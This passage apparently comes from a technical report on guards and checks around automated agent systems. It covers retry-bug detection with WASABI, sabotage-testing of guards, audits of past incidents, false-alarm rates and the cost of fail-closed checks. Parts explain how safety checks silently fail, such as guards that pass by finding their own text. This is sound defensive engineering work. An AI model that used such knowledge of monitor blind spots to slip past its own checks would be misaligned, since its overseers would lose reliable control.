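In eight Java systems, WASABI's testing found 42 bugs and its static analysis found 87. Both methods found the same 20, so the total was 109 distinct bugs. The overlap was small because tests did not reach many retries and GPT-4 often overlooked retries in long files. WASABI also raised 82 false alarms. Testing took about ten hours for most systems, and GPT-4 cost about $8 per system.

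WASABI would be less useful for finding lost refusals. Only its static analysis checks for errors that a program wrongly retries or fails to retry, and it finds them by looking for inconsistencies, such as a ZooKeeper error that the code retried in 17 of 20 places. It found eight bugs this way, none involving an error type specific to permissions. If a project retried permission failures everywhere, WASABI would not flag them.

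To test the new wrapper, a developer could make the service deny a request and count the attempts. Khan's method works for halts, because a log of when each action took effect shows whether any took effect after the stop. Neither test needs a model, so developers can easily run both after every change to the code.

### Sabotaging the guards

A safety check that never raises an alarm may be working or broken. Wu therefore tests every new guard by breaking the rule it protects, confirming that it raises an alarm, and then undoing the change. These tests revealed the 67 checks that had been running empty code, as well as guards that always passed because they searched the code for a required phrase and found it in their own text.

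Wu later tried 16 kinds of damage on the whole system, ten from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The guards caught all 16, but only after Wu had added more guards in response to the first results.

A separate review examined whether the system's automatic audit could have caught the first 15 incidents before they happened. The audit would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu judged that guards added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents.

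These figures suggest that guards are much better at stopping known failures than new ones. Wu also found that a lesson lasted only if it became an automatic check of all the code. None of the failures covered by such a check had recurred by the end of the study, whereas the missing import that Wu fixed in only one script soon reappeared in others. But the study lasted just eight weeks, and Wu and Claude judged their own guards.

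### False alarms, lost availability and new boundaries

The airline gates varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42, 40 of them wrongly.

Even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 actions are forbidden, and a check catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block 99 forbidden actions and 999 acceptable ones, so 91% of its alarms will be false. People who see that many false alarms are likely to start approving everything. SilentGuard, the scaffold from Dip and colleagues, withholds a result only if the result fails an exact test. If the result instead doesn't match a pattern learned from earlier replies, SilentGuard only warns the agent, since the pattern may be wrong.

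Checks that fail closed also make a system less available. If an action needs five independent checks and each works 99.9% of the time, about one action in 200 will be blocked because a check is down (1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005). That rate is acceptable for deleting records but not for reading a web page. It is also a reason to put one good check close to the action instead of five along the way.

The objection about complexity is the hardest to answer because every new guard is also new code with boundaries of its own. Wu built a program to compare the jobs that should be running with the actual schedule and correct any differences. It caused three incidents, and a duplicate entry kept returning to the schedule until Wu stopped the program from making changes. A retry function written to fix one silent failure silently ended about 20 other scripts partway through. Khan's formal checks of SoundGate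 found two bugs in its design or code, including one that could let an action in one run interfere with an action of the same label in another run.

Wu now tries to remove an equivalent mechanism before adding a new one. Incidents became less frequent over the next five weeks, though Wu cautions that there may be other reasons. The end-to-end argument is another reason for simplicity. If the database enforces the legal hold, the invoices are safe even when all four layers above it mishandle the refusal. Those layers still have to carry the reason back to the user, but a mistake there would cause confusion instead of lost records.
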